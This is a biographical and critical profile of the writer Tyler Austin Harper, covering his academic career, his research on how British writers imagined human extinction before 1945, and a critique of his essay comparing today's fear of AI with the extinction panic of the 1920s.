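# Tyler Austin Harper: scholar of human extinction and writer on AI

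## Education, teaching at Bates College and the move to The Atlantic

Tyler Austin Harper is a literary scholar and journalist whose academic work is about how writers have imagined human extinction. In 2020 he joined Bates College, a small liberal arts college in Maine, as an assistant professor of environmental studies. He left in 2025 to become a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, an American magazine of politics and culture.

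Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is about human extinction, and Harper, a literary scholar, came to it through the history of extinction fears. Many AI researchers consider advanced AI an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. People who think AI may well destroy humanity are informally, and often dismissively, called "AI doomers". Salon's *Tyler Austin Harper* lists his expertise as human extinction and existential risk. The Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers that hosted him as a speaker in 2024, presented his research on the years before 1945 as background to current arguments about AI, nuclear war and climate change. That year he also published a *New York Times* essay comparing the fear of AI with an extinction panic of the 1920s, and he has since written about chatbots in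 colleges and in private life.

Harper's degrees are all in literature. They prepare him to judge where a fear comes from and how earlier generations told the same story, but much less to judge what a particular AI system will be able to do.

### Education

Harper entered Haverford College, near Philadelphia, planning to major in English and then go to medical or law school. He recalled in Haverford College's *Tyler Harper '14* that by his second year he had decided to pursue a doctorate in comparative literature instead. He graduated in 2014 with a B.A. in English.

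He first studied science fiction academically in a course taught by Asali Solomon, an English professor at Haverford, who assigned Octavia Butler's "Bloodchild", a short story about humans who carry the eggs of an alien species. Harper said the course showed him that scholars could study science fiction as seriously as Romantic poetry or literary modernism. He named Solomon and three other teachers, one of them at neighboring Bryn Mawr, as the mentors who prepared him for graduate school, and credited them with much of his desire to teach at a liberal arts college. Bates was such a college, though he later became disappointed with it.

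After Haverford, Harper earned an M.A. and then, in 2020, a Ph.D. in comparative literature at New York University (NYU), with a dissertation on human extinction in British science fiction. Comparative literature is the study of writing across languages, nations and disciplines. Harper works across disciplines, comparing mostly British writing with the history of science.

### Teaching at Bates

Bates College introduced Harper in the fall of 2020 as one of nine new tenure-track professors. Tenure-track professors at American universities serve a trial period, usually about six years, before the university decides whether they may stay permanently.

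Environmental studies has a subject but no single method, and colleges staff it with ecologists, economists, historians and literary scholars. Harper's degrees are in literature, and when he arrived at Bates he told the college how he connected the two fields. He said that nineteenth- and early twentieth-century science fiction left behind the belief that large technological projects can deal with a threat to the species. He saw that belief in the hope that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, will take care of global warming. He considered clinging to such a remedy "a way to avoid thinking about climate change as a political crisis". Catastrophes fall unequally on different racial groups and nations, and he thought that novelists who imagine the world after climate change could make readers ask who gets to live in it.

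His courses followed from this. "Catastrophes and Hope" dealt with stories of ecological disaster, and "Climate Fiction" with climate change in recent novels, comics and films. In "Extinction", students looked at how historical developments since the nineteenth century had shaped the way writers, thinkers and artists picture the loss of a species. He regularly taught Butler's novel *Dawn*, in which aliens rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and want to interbreed with them. Harper had students identify the worldviews in the book, note which characters held each one, and trace where the views clashed and how Butler reconciled them. He has read real predictions of disaster in much the same way, paying attention to who is making them.

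That habit was already visible in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the college asked him whether humanity would survive, Harper called himself an optimist. He added that extinction interested him partly because people "with tremendous power and wealth" took it so seriously. His examples were Silicon Valley figures building compounds in New Zealand in case of a climate catastrophe and Elon Musk's plan for a colony on Mars as a backup for Earth. He said academics had a duty to think about the subject too and to point out oversimplifications in news about such plans. He did not mention AI in these remarks, but they show his suspicion of rich technologists who plan for the end of the world.

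### From academic journals to The Atlantic

While at Bates, Harper published in scholarly journals, including *Science Fiction Studies*, *Paradoxa* and *Modern Language Quarterly*, and worked on a book about the idea of human extinction before the atomic bomb. He also wrote for general readers. An early biography, Syndicate's *Tyler Austin Harper*, lists only the online magazine *Slate* and the *Los Angeles Review of Books* as outlets for this work. By late 2022 he had also written for *Mother Jones*, a left-leaning magazine, and The Daily Beast, a news and opinion site that ran two of his articles on Musk that November. In the first, he presented Musk as a man who believes he is saving the world, whatever blunders he makes. In the second, he discussed the false reports and talk of a third world war that spread on Twitter after a missile struck Poland, and warned that the platform under Musk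 could not cope with an international crisis.

In 2023 he began writing for the largest American newspapers, at first mainly about race and universities. His *New York Times* essay *I Teach at an Elite College* appeared in June. Fea (2023), in *Elite college prof*, quoted its central claim that affirmative action was necessary but had helped to produce a "warped and race-obsessed" university culture. In July he and Amanda Shendruk wrote in *The Washington Post* about the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which they read as two versions of one frightening story about the start of an imperiled age. In September he wrote in the *Post* about Ibram X. Kendi, the historian and writer on antiracism, during a controversy over Kendi's work at Boston University. Harper counted himself among left-wing commentators and wrote that the failure was "as much ours as it is his", a line that Fea (2023) used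 as the headline of *Ibram X. Kendi's "failure, intellectual and moral, is as much ours*.

*The Atlantic* began to publish him in the same year. In her introduction to *Alumni Spotlight*, an interview with Harper on the alumni page of NYU's comparative literature department, Professor Jillian Porter wrote that he had "recently signed on" with the magazine as a regular contributing writer. The interview was online by July 2024, so the arrangement began that year or shortly before. The role is not a staff position, and Harper kept his job at Bates. Bunk's *Tyler Austin Harper*, a listing on a site that collects writing about American history, includes two of his *Atlantic* articles from spring 2024. One reviews Percival Everett's retelling of *Huckleberry Finn*. In the other, about the campus protests of 2024, he argued that universities had spent years telling students that activism was welcome,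 and that the students had believed them.

About a year later, around the end of May 2025, *The Atlantic* announced that Harper would become a staff writer. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor in chief, praised the range of his work, citing his writing on extreme fishing off Montauk, gun ownership and ChatGPT on college campuses, according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Hires Three Staff Writers*. Harper was one of many recruits. A later MediaPost notice, *'The Atlantic' Hires 4 New Editorial Staffers*, names fourteen staff writers the magazine had recently hired.

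AI has been only one of his subjects there. RealClearBooks' archive of his articles, *Tyler Austin Harper*, lists pieces from June to November 2025 about Peter Benchley, the author of *Jaws*; a memoir of delivering mail in Appalachia; a documentary about obsessive bird-watchers; and *The Simpsons*. He writes about AI occasionally, as a cultural critic, rather than following the industry week by week as a technology reporter would.

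Harper was almost certainly an assistant professor when he left Bates, although sources differ. The Atlantic's announcement, excerpted in Briefly's *The Atlantic Hires Jenna Johnson and Dan Zak as Senior Editors*, calls him an associate professor. MediaPost and the National Education Policy Center, or NEPC (2026), a research center at the University of Colorado Boulder, call him an assistant professor. American colleges usually promote professors to associate when they grant tenure, and Harper left before he came up for it, according to Evisions' *HEat Index, Issue 118* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells software to universities. Bates also called him an assistant professor when he was already a contributing writer, on a page that mentions his article *ChatGPT Doesn't Have to Ruin College*.

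### The 2026 essay on leaving Bates

Harper explained why he left in *Why I Quit the Tenure Track*, an *Atlantic* essay published on August 10, 2026, and covered by NPR, *The Chronicle of Higher Education* and *The Washington Post*. Harper (2026) accused elite colleges of "inclusive exclusion", by which he meant that they could keep raising tuition, rejecting more applicants, enlarging their endowments and exploiting adjuncts (teachers on short, poorly paid contracts) as long as the students who paid and the teachers they exploited became more diverse. Progressive moral language took hold on these campuses just as they came under pressure over tuition and student debt. He argued that colleges adopted it because it cost less than lowering tuition or hiring more tenure-track professors.

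The evidence comes largely from his own years at Bates. Harper wrote that he had been a "DEI hire" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He said he was more than qualified, but would probably not have got the job if he were not Black. Colleagues steered him toward what he called "Minority Work", such as helping to organize Martin Luther King Jr. Day, though he had no expertise on King. During one faculty search, he came to believe colleagues were ready to choose a much weaker candidate because of her race, and began to wonder whether other recent minority hires were qualified. He called what he had seen "a sort of woke Jim Crow", a reference to the laws that once enforced segregation in the American South.

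He also opposed a proposal that every major include a course on race, power, privilege and colonialism. The College Fix's *Professor turned writer-whistleblower exposes rot in modern academia* reprints his objections. He told a faculty meeting that the rule would violate academic freedom, that the extra teaching would probably fall on minority professors, and that scientists with no training in the subject would teach it badly, which would especially hurt students of color.

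Conservative writers on education mostly welcomed the essay. The College Fix said the same story could be told at virtually any elite liberal arts college, but offered no evidence from another college. City Journal's *Did the Collapse of Tenure Make the Academy Woke?* (2026) agreed that Harper's account was compelling but argued that his explanation "only goes so far".

NEPC collected replies from two of its fellows. One was Julian Vasquez Heilig, a professor at Western Michigan University and a former dean and provost. In *He Picked a Fight With Black America. I'm Here to Finish It*, Vasquez Heilig (2026) agreed with Harper that universities tokenize professors of color, load them with extra service because of their race and exploit teachers on insecure contracts while issuing statements about justice. But he argued that colleges' bad behavior around race does not show that pursuing racial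 equity caused it. He added that search committees disagree all the time about the quality of research, and that a single disputed search cannot support a theory of higher education. He found it worse that Harper, who had felt the suspicion that a Black professor had not earned his place, then extended it to others. Vasquez Heilig also thought that Harper's race made some readers feel permitted to hold views they would hesitate to voice themselves, though he acknowledged that this did not affect whether the views were right.

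The objection about the single search is strong against Harper's doubts about other people's qualifications. It is weaker against his complaint about tuition and adjuncts, which does not depend on that search and which Vasquez Heilig partly shares. But Tyler Harper also claims that colleges took up moral language as a cheap substitute for reform, and one professor's experience of one college can only suggest that this is true of many institutions. The other NEPC fellow, Shaun Harper of the University of Southern California, made this point without naming the essay or its author. He wrote that a college that wants to know whether its own staff have had similar experiences would do better to survey them than to pay six figures for a visiting speaker.

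## Research on how writers imagined human extinction before the atomic bomb

Harper finished his dissertation, "The Specter of Extinction: Environmental Nihilism in British Science Fiction (1800–1945)", in May 2020. He then began a book on the same subject, "The Paranoid Animal: Human Extinction Before the Bomb". His early biography on Syndicate described the title as provisional. By late 2024, the Federalist Society reported that he had a contract for the book with Princeton University Press. As of December 2026, there is no sign that it has been published.

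Harper argues that between 1800 and 1945, British writers and scientists gradually stopped seeing human extinction as a fate and came to see it as a risk they could reduce. He ties each change of attitude to an event in science or war.

### From fate to risk

Harper told the linguist John McWhorter that the history of imagining human extinction begins with mammoths, in an April 2024 conversation posted in New Savanna's *Why We Started to Fear Extinction* (2024). Many eighteenth-century naturalists doubted that a species could disappear, because its loss would leave a gap in God's creation. Some expected explorers to find living mammoths in unmapped country. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared mammoth fossils with the bones of living elephants and concluded that they came from a different species. He argued that nobody could have overlooked so large an animal if it were still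 alive. Once naturalists accepted that one species had gone extinct, people could ask whether humans would too.

Cuvier thought that sudden upheavals had wiped out the lost species, a view known as catastrophism. According to Harper, catastrophism influenced the Romantic writers of the following decades, who imagined an end that people could not prevent. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills almost everyone, and illness and accidents then kill all but one man.

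Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made a different attitude possible. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Harper (2021) wrote that Darwin made extinction boring by making it a regular part of evolution, the result of small changes that add up over very long periods. Harper reasoned that people can foresee a slow and regular process, and therefore plan against it. Many of Darwin's readers accepted that humans were animals that could die out, but believed that only humans could worry about their evolutionary future or act to protect it. The title of Harper's book comes from this belief. He calls the human species "the paranoid animal", echoing Aristotle's description of man as the political animal.

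The last change came with the atomic bombs of 1945. Harper told Bates College that writers before the bombs had seen nature as the main threat to humanity, and that afterwards people recognized that humans might cause their own extinction. His later writing makes this break less sharp. In the 2021 review, he said that many British intellectuals after Darwin already considered humanity the greatest danger to itself. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) also quotes writers of the 1920s who expected new weapons to wipe out the species. The bomb attached an existing fear to a real weapon, so 1945 works better as the end of a period of study than as the start of that fear.

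### Environmental nihilism in The Time Machine

Harper defines "environmental nihilism" as the threat of meaninglessness that comes from recognizing that "nature is completely indifferent to human existence". Western moral thought had given humans a special place in the world. If the world would carry on just as well without them, that place is in doubt even while everyone is still alive.

Harper cites the novelists Shelley, Edward Bulwer-Lytton and H.G. Wells as examples of writers who saw nature as the main threat. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) connects the danger to the species with the danger to its values. A Victorian inventor, the Time Traveller, visits the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, childlike people who live in decaying palaces and do no work. He first supposes that humanity has conquered nature so completely that nobody needs strength or intelligence any more. Then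 he discovers the Morlocks, who live underground, tend machines and come up at night to catch and eat the Eloi. He decides that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from the workers. Evolution has adapted each group to its way of life without making either wiser or better than the Victorians, and intelligence has faded because comfort made it useless.

The Traveller continues in stages to more than thirty million years in the future. At one stop, giant crabs crawl over a beach under a huge red sun. At the last, the crabs are gone, the cold is bitter, and the only animal he sees is a round black thing with tentacles, hopping about near the water. Wells never shows the end of humanity, which happens somewhere between two stops, and the Traveller does not find out when.

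In the epilogue, the narrator says the Traveller saw civilization as a foolish heap that would eventually fall on the people who built it. If so, the narrator says, "it remains for us to live as though it were not so". He keeps two withered flowers that an Eloi woman gave the Traveller, and takes them as evidence that gratitude and tenderness outlasted intelligence. The narrator chooses to live by these values even though nothing in the novel's natural world supports them.

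Some of the bleakness may come from the Traveller himself. In *Beyond the Certainty of the Dinner Party*, Fagan argues that the Traveller expected a utopia, is horrified to be wrong, and so misses the new opportunities that the distant future offers. This suggests a limit to Harper's concept, because an indifferent nature threatens meaning mainly for people who had expected nature to favor them. Later novelists also held on to human values while imagining human extinction. *After Humanity* argues that Clifford D. Simak's *City* (1952) and Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985) have a humanism hidden under their pessimism, though Wells expressed his openly through the flowers.

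### Works that do not fit the pattern

*The Time Machine* is also a problem for Harper's chronology. It appeared 36 years after the *Origin*, and Wells had studied biology under Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender. Harper holds that writers were by then coming to see extinction as something people might prevent, yet nobody in the novel can do anything about the dying sun.

Wells took the dying sun from physics. The second law of thermodynamics implies that useful energy runs down over time, and in the 1850s physicists concluded from it that the sun would eventually cool and the Earth would become uninhabitable. This cooling is as slow and regular as any process Darwin described, but foreseeing it does not help anyone stop it. Harper's step from "slow" to "manageable" therefore holds only if people also have some power over the cause. The literary scholar Terry Harpold traces the fatalism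 of environmental science fiction to the second law in an essay that the University of Florida lists among his work in press or in progress.

In *Fast lapsing back into barbarism*, Bulfin discusses two other gloomy late Victorian novels, Richard Jefferies's *After London* (1885) and George Griffith's *Olga Romanoff* (1894), as examples of fiction in which war or natural disaster returns society to a barbarous past. Both books have survivors, so they are better evidence against a general Victorian faith in progress than against Harper's claim about extinction.

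Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871) is both fatalistic and precautionary. Its narrator finds an underground people, the Vril-ya, who control an energy called vril that gives them telepathic and telekinetic powers (McCullough, *Underground aliens and the future of humanity in 1871*). He believes they will one day surface and inevitably destroy humanity, but says he is writing to forewarn people. The plot fits Harper's remark that early Darwinian science fiction dwelt on competition between species. However, Rich, in *Edward Bulwer-Lytton's Pre-Industrial Dream*, notes that critics have tended to read the Vril-ya's ideal society as satire, and that very few have taken it literally. Bulwer-Lytton may therefore have used the end of humanity to make fun of politics without expecting it to happen.

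There are exceptions among the Romantics as well. Paul (2024) argues that the plague in *The Last Man* leads people to cooperate and take part in politics rather than causing chaos. Harper is right that Shelley's characters cannot prevent the end, but Paul's reading shows that they can still choose how to live until it comes. Weather, as well as geology, influenced these writers. Romantic Circles' *Writing Romanticism at the End of the World* connects Romantic visions of the end with the "year without a summer" of 1816, when the previous year's eruption of an Indonesian volcano chilled Europe.

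Even the starting point of 1796 is open to challenge. *Quarantines* (2023) compares several extinction narratives, including a German-language cantata from 1777, *Der lezte Mensch* ("The Last Human"), which predates Cuvier's work on mammoths by nineteen years. It also includes Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's French novel *Le Dernier Homme*, published in 1805, two decades before Shelley's. The Bible already foretold the end of the world, so writers could imagine a last man without Cuvier. Harper could reply that the biblical end is part of God's plan, whereas a species that dies out like the mammoth simply stops existing. But the French and German works suggest that a study confined to Britain will miss some of the idea's early history.

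None of these cases refutes Harper's claim that fatalism was dominant in the Romantic era and that a different view developed after Darwin. A handful of famous novels cannot show whether an attitude was dominant, because that depends on how many works shared it.

### Comparison with Moynihan and Torres

Two other scholars have written long histories of the same idea. Thomas Moynihan, an Oxford historian, published *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres published *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* in 2023. Both agree with Harper that human extinction is a modern idea, that science made it believable, and that it differs from a religious apocalypse.

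They disagree about when the important changes came. Moynihan attributes them to Enlightenment science and philosophy. According to New Books Network's summary, he sees today's attempts to measure and reduce existential threats as continuing a project that began more than two centuries ago. He therefore traces the wish to manage the danger to the period when the Romantics Harper discusses thought nothing could be done.

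Torres divides the history into five "existential moods", or widely shared attitudes to human survival. During the first, from antiquity to the 1850s, most people in the West thought humanity could not die out, largely because of Christian belief. The second began when the second law of thermodynamics convinced many people that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable whatever humans did. The third began with nuclear weapons. In the fourth, from the 1980s, scientists came to accept that an asteroid or another natural disaster could kill everyone. The fifth began around 2000 with the fear that future technologies would be even more dangerous.

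Harper sees people in the late nineteenth century learning to manage extinction, while Torres sees them learning that it was certain. Both can be right, because the threats were on different timescales. A reader in 1895 could believe that good government or controlled breeding would save humanity from decay over the next thousand years, and also that the sun would eventually go out. *The Time Machine* includes both kinds of threat. The split between Eloi and Morlocks grows out of Victorian class divisions, which reformers could hope to change, but no one could stop the sun from dying. Harper's account explains the nearer dangers much better than the distant ones.

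Harper's attention to fiction brings in how it would feel to know that the sun will cool, which a history of scientific theories can easily miss. A novelist has to imagine a person living through what a physicist can calculate. By stopping at 1945, Harper also gives more room to what people proposed to do about extinction before nuclear weapons dominated the subject. One of their main proposals was eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

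### Eugenics and technical remedies

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement with a book published in 1883. By 1909 the English physician Caleb Saleeby had declared that eugenics would save the world. In Harper's view, eugenics grew out of the Darwinian idea that extinction was a manageable risk. If the species could decay, controlled breeding looked like a way to protect it.

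His main complaint about *X-Risk* was that Moynihan left this out. According to Harper, the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. Moynihan presented the British geneticist J.B.S. Haldane as taking on the daring task of redirecting human evolution, and suggested that Haldane's idea of growing embryos outside the womb anticipated radical feminism. Harper objected that Haldane meant the technique as a tool of eugenics, and Haldane's text supports Harper. In *Daedalus* (1923), which describes an imagined future, Haldane wrote that civilization would have collapsed without the technique because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population".

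Harper also called the omission obviously intentional, which is much harder to prove. He was otherwise fairly mild about the people who study existential risk today, and called their aim of protecting future generations laudable. Torres had written that the philosophy of Nick Bostrom, who helped found Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contained all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe. Harper thought this hyperbolic. He argued instead that many eugenicists had also meant well. Haldane opposed imperialism, and the biologist Julian Huxley spoke out against the Nazi program. This history is a good reason to be careful when someone proposes harsh measures for the sake of the species, but not a reason to oppose measures unrelated to breeding, such as tracking asteroids.

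Harper's article *Unequal Survival*, published in the journal *Paradoxa*, applied the same criticism to stories about climate change. He found in them a "paranoid anthropocentrism", the belief that a hostile environment always threatens humanity and that humans alone can consciously direct their own survival. Together, these ideas make extreme measures seem both necessary and possible. Harper discussed Alfonso Cuarón's film *Children of Men*, Jeanette Winterson's novel *The Stone Gods* and Haldane's "The Last Judgement", in which a specially bred branch of humanity settles on Venus while the people who stay on Earth die. He argued that such works often appeal to "the good of the species" to justify extreme measures with an unspoken racial side, an appeal that can obscure which people will be saved.

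The same suspicion led Harper, when he arrived at Bates, to object to the faith in geoengineering, which he traced to early science fiction. That faith does resemble the earlier ideas, but the resemblance does not show that they caused it. Someone who has never read Wells or Haldane may support geoengineering research because governments have been slow to cut emissions.

Huxley is Harper's most striking example of confidence in technical remedies. In 1936 he warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, he told about 18,000 people at a meeting on nuclear weapons in Madison Square Garden that dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions would melt the ice and give the Earth a warmer, more pleasant climate.

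## The argument that fear of AI repeats the extinction panic of the 1920s

Harper's fullest statement on AI and extinction is his *New York Times* essay of January 26, 2024. He used the example of the 1920s to argue that despair about human nature makes disaster more likely. He accepted that AI may be dangerous. He had come to the subject through the people who worried about it most, and several of them were very rich.

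### The route to writing about AI

In 2020 Harper told Bates College that he was interested in powerful people who took extinction seriously. A year later, in his review of Moynihan's *X-Risk*, he wrote about who funded academic research on existential risk. Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, had co-founded research centers in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Musk sat on the advisory boards of both and had given each one millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had pledged more than $15 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Harper noted that these researchers paid particular attention to AI, but he did not ask whether that attention was justified.

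Musk was also the subject of two articles Harper wrote for The Daily Beast in November 2022. In *Elon Musk's Twitter Cannot Handle the Vortex of Misinformation*, published twelve days before ChatGPT came out, Harper called Musk's wish to save humanity a "misplaced, megalomaniacal obsession". To show how badly Twitter might handle a real emergency, he imagined Russia using a small nuclear weapon in Crimea and a fake President Biden account then announcing that missiles would reach the United States in twenty minutes.

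The following July, Harper and Shendruk's *The 'Barbie' and 'Oppenheimer' movie craze tells a dark story* discussed the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans are the main influence on the planet's environment. Plutonium from bomb tests and plastic from consumer goods both mark its beginning in the rocks, and the chemical company DuPont produced both. They argued that the harm from plastic is easier to overlook because plastic goods please people, while the bomb frightens them. The article did not mention AI. In December 2023, Harper came closer to the subject on a podcast, *Extinction Talk and All That College Stuff with Tyler Austin Harper*, where he discussed the history of extinction literature, the books that technology moguls read and the dangers of science fiction.

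The *Times* essay followed six weeks later. In a newsletter introducing it (The New York Times, 2024), Harper traced his interest in catastrophe to a childhood near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. His grandparents had refused to evacuate, and their lack of fear still fascinated him.

### What counts as an extinction panic

Harper begins the essay with a dinner after a talk on climate justice. A student who took planetary catastrophe for granted asked the speaker whether she would need to buy guns. Harper thought such views had become common, and he saw the same mood in worries about pandemics, falling birth rates, nuclear war and AI. For AI, he cited the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which he attributed at least partly to a dispute about whether AI could soon threaten humanity with extinction.

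Harper argues that people have always feared the end of the world, but that the fear rises sharply when science, technology or international politics changes fast, and subsides as people absorb the change. He calls these episodes extinction panics, "periods of acute pessimism about humanity's future". He later adds a stricter condition, that an episode is a panic because people are convinced humanity is "flawed and beyond redemption" and bound to destroy itself.

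These definitions cover different people. An engineer who thinks AI may well kill everyone and is trying to prevent it is acutely pessimistic but does not believe the end is certain. Harper mostly needs the broad definition for his history, because he is collecting gloomy statements from one decade, but he needs the strict one for his criticism, because only people who think disaster is unavoidable have a reason to stop trying.

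### The evidence from the 1920s

Most of Harper's evidence concerns weapons. In September 1924 Winston Churchill published "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", warning that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. He asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might someday "blast a township at a stroke". Harper links this gloom to Churchill's move to the right, noting that Churchill returned to Parliament with Conservative support the next month. He concedes that the timing may be a coincidence.

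Wells and Haldane, both socialists, were just as bleak. Wells predicted that people would fail to learn from the First World War and would fight more wars, ending in extinction or a degradation nobody could yet imagine. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them. The philosopher and eugenicist F.C.S. Schiller reported that "our best prophets" feared humanity would use its knowledge to commit suicide.

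Harper's other cases are about machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity. When the play reached Tokyo, it alarmed Makoto Nishimura, a biology professor, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots as a defense. R. Austin Freeman, a popular detective novelist, argued in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921) that reliance on new technology was degrading the species and might end it. Harper sees the same worries in today's AI engineers, who want thinking machines to share human values, fear that people who depend on them will lose their ingenuity, and sometimes fear that the machines will take over.

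The parallels are real, and they show that people feared intelligent machines long before the machines existed. But they are not evidence that the public as a whole was in a panic. Nearly all the people Harper cites are well-known men, and people can enjoy a play about murderous robots without expecting real ones.

Several of the men Harper cites also fail the strict definition, because they were frightened but had not concluded that nothing could be done. Churchill's essay ends with an appeal to support the League of Nations, which he considered the only path to safety. Harper quotes the phrase "but a pale preliminary" as the essay's despairing conclusion, but it comes from that appeal. Wells spent much of the decade campaigning for a world state. Haldane's remark comes from *Callinicus*, his defense of chemical warfare, where he goes on to say that releasing the energy of the atom was a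 very remote prospect. Nishimura finished his robot, a large seated figure that could change its expression and write, in 1928.

### Elite panic

Harper proposes that extinction panics are also "elite panics", fears that powerful people create and spread during social change because they worry about losing their privileges. Sociologists of disaster generally use the phrase more narrowly, for officials' fear of how ordinary people will behave in an emergency. Harper writes that the elites of the 1920s were eugenicists, politicians such as Churchill and scientists such as Haldane. Today they are politicians, executives and technologists. He thinks they share a belief that people are naturally vicious and selfish.

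Eugenics fits this description well. In a 1928 lecture that Harper discussed in his 2021 review, the physician Charles John Bond presented a fear about his own class as a fear for the species. He compared the "biologically feeble" poor to cancer cells and warned that they threatened humanity by having more children than the wealthy.

Anxiety about losing privilege explains fear of AI less well, because the executives who warn about AI stand to gain wealth and power from the change they describe. A critic could say instead that they issue the warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, but then their motive would be profit, and the fear might be insincere. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer whom Harper quotes, gave up a job at Google to warn people. A person with a selfish reason to believe something may also still be right about it.

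The published replies accepted this part of the argument. *Doomerism as reactionary elitism* (2024), a post on the American political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, called the point about elite anxiety particularly sharp. It objected only that Harper had left out the worldwide revival of fascist and similar movements, which also treat life as a permanent struggle against apocalyptic threats. The post quotes the scene in *The Great Gatsby* in which the wealthy Tom Buchanan worries that the white race will be "utterly submerged". The scene strengthens Harper's case about race and birth rates but adds nothing about AI.

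In a Spanish-language reading note for a project on existential risk at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, Samuel Carmona (2024) concluded that elites spread panic to serve their own aims. That goes further than Harper, who says that elites "created and curated" these fears but mostly describes people who were afraid themselves.

Neither reply examines the history. The points above about Churchill and Haldane, and the objections below about the Geneva Protocol, survivorship, accurate forecasts and timing, do not come from either reply.

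### Fatalism and the Geneva Protocol

Harper's main practical claim is that fatalism can be self-fulfilling. If people believe that self-destruction is part of human nature, they have no reason to work for a better outcome. They come to see survival as a contest over scarce resources and prepare to protect themselves, like the student who asked about guns. Shared problems then get worse because fewer people work on them. Harper also thinks certainty is comforting, because nobody has a duty to prevent an inevitable disaster.

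Harper uses poison gas to show that action can work. In 1924, Churchill warned that only the first chapter of the history of chemical warfare had been written. Less than a year later, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War.

The qualifier "European battlefields" is important because Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China. The Protocol banned using these weapons but allowed countries to make and store them, and the main powers in Europe held back partly because they expected their enemies to retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation would help less with AI if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems. Still, Harper needs to show only that disaster was not inevitable, and the Protocol is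 reasonable evidence for that.

The treaty is poor evidence that panic prevents action. Governments signed it in the middle of the decade that Harper describes as panicked, when memories of gas in the trenches were fresh, and alarm may well have helped to produce it. Harper could answer that the negotiators were worried rather than panicked, a distinction that is important to him because he writes that people should worry about AI but not panic. But the only way he gives to tell the two apart is whether people acted, and that test makes it true by definition that panic discourages action.

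### What Harper wants done about AI

Harper does not dismiss the danger. He writes that the resemblance to the 1920s "doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis", and calls today's problems fundamentally new. He wants well-funded government programs and international cooperation that take "A.I. and other existential risks seriously", and he objects to leaving AI, clean energy and space exploration to private companies and billionaires. He also rejects the idea that people are too greedy to develop AI slowly and safely, so he evidently thinks doing so is possible and worthwhile.

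The people he criticizes would welcome much of this. Many AI doomers also want governments to restrain private companies, though they usually think the danger is greater than he does.

A month later Harper discussed the essay with Sean Illing on *The Gray Area*, a podcast from the news site Vox. According to Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), he discussed both the most outlandish predictions about AI and some of its more plausible problems. In the essay, Harper says that history helps separate the smoke of old alarmism from "the very real fires", but he does not say which fears about AI are which. He also does not rely there on a technical argument about what the systems can do, such as his 2025 claim that LLMs do not understand anything.

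### Survivorship

Harper writes that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, yet the species is still here, and he takes comfort from this. But if an earlier panic had ended in extinction, nobody would be alive to write its history, so historians can only study the panics that people survived.

Humanity's survival of past panics does not settle whether the dangers behind them were small. Suppose there were four panics, each over a danger that had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Historians in the worlds that survived would see the same record of four panics and four survivals as historians in a world where the danger had been zero every time. Philosophers disagree about how far people may treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

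Harper's best answer is that many failed predictions were about disasters that would have left witnesses. Experts in the 1960s and 1970s warned of famine and overpopulation, and people in the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s expected machines to replace human labor. Historians would have been around to record either disaster, so survivorship does not explain these failures. The failures are a fair reason to distrust confident forecasters, but they are much weaker evidence about AI in particular. An expert's mistake about food supplies has no bearing on whether engineers can control a new kind of machine, and a forecast about automation that fails in one decade may just be early.

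### Warnings that proved correct

Some of Harper's own examples were good forecasts. He grants that Cold War fears of nuclear weapons rested on "all-too-real threats", and he says that Wells correctly foresaw a scientific war with far bigger bombs. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb was far larger than that, but it had the force of about fifteen thousand tons. Haldane made two statements about the atom, and the reassuring one was wrong. He thought people would be taking holidays on the moon before anyone had solved the problem of releasing atomic energy, but the bomb arrived twenty years later.

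Harper acknowledges this at the end of the essay. He writes that people today live in the world that many in the 1920s saw coming, and are surviving it, "at least for now". His best reply is that the prophets correctly predicted the weapon but got the outcome wrong because they underestimated people's ability to live with it. That is a good argument against certainty. It also means that a fear can be part of an extinction panic and still identify a real danger, so calling the fear of AI a panic cannot show that it is exaggerated.

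The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) makes a similar point about a book by two prominent AI doomers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and groups this with other failed predictions, such as Malthus's forecast of a population disaster. But the reviewer adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". To judge whether the book is right, a reader has to examine its argument about the technology.

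### The hundred-year schedule
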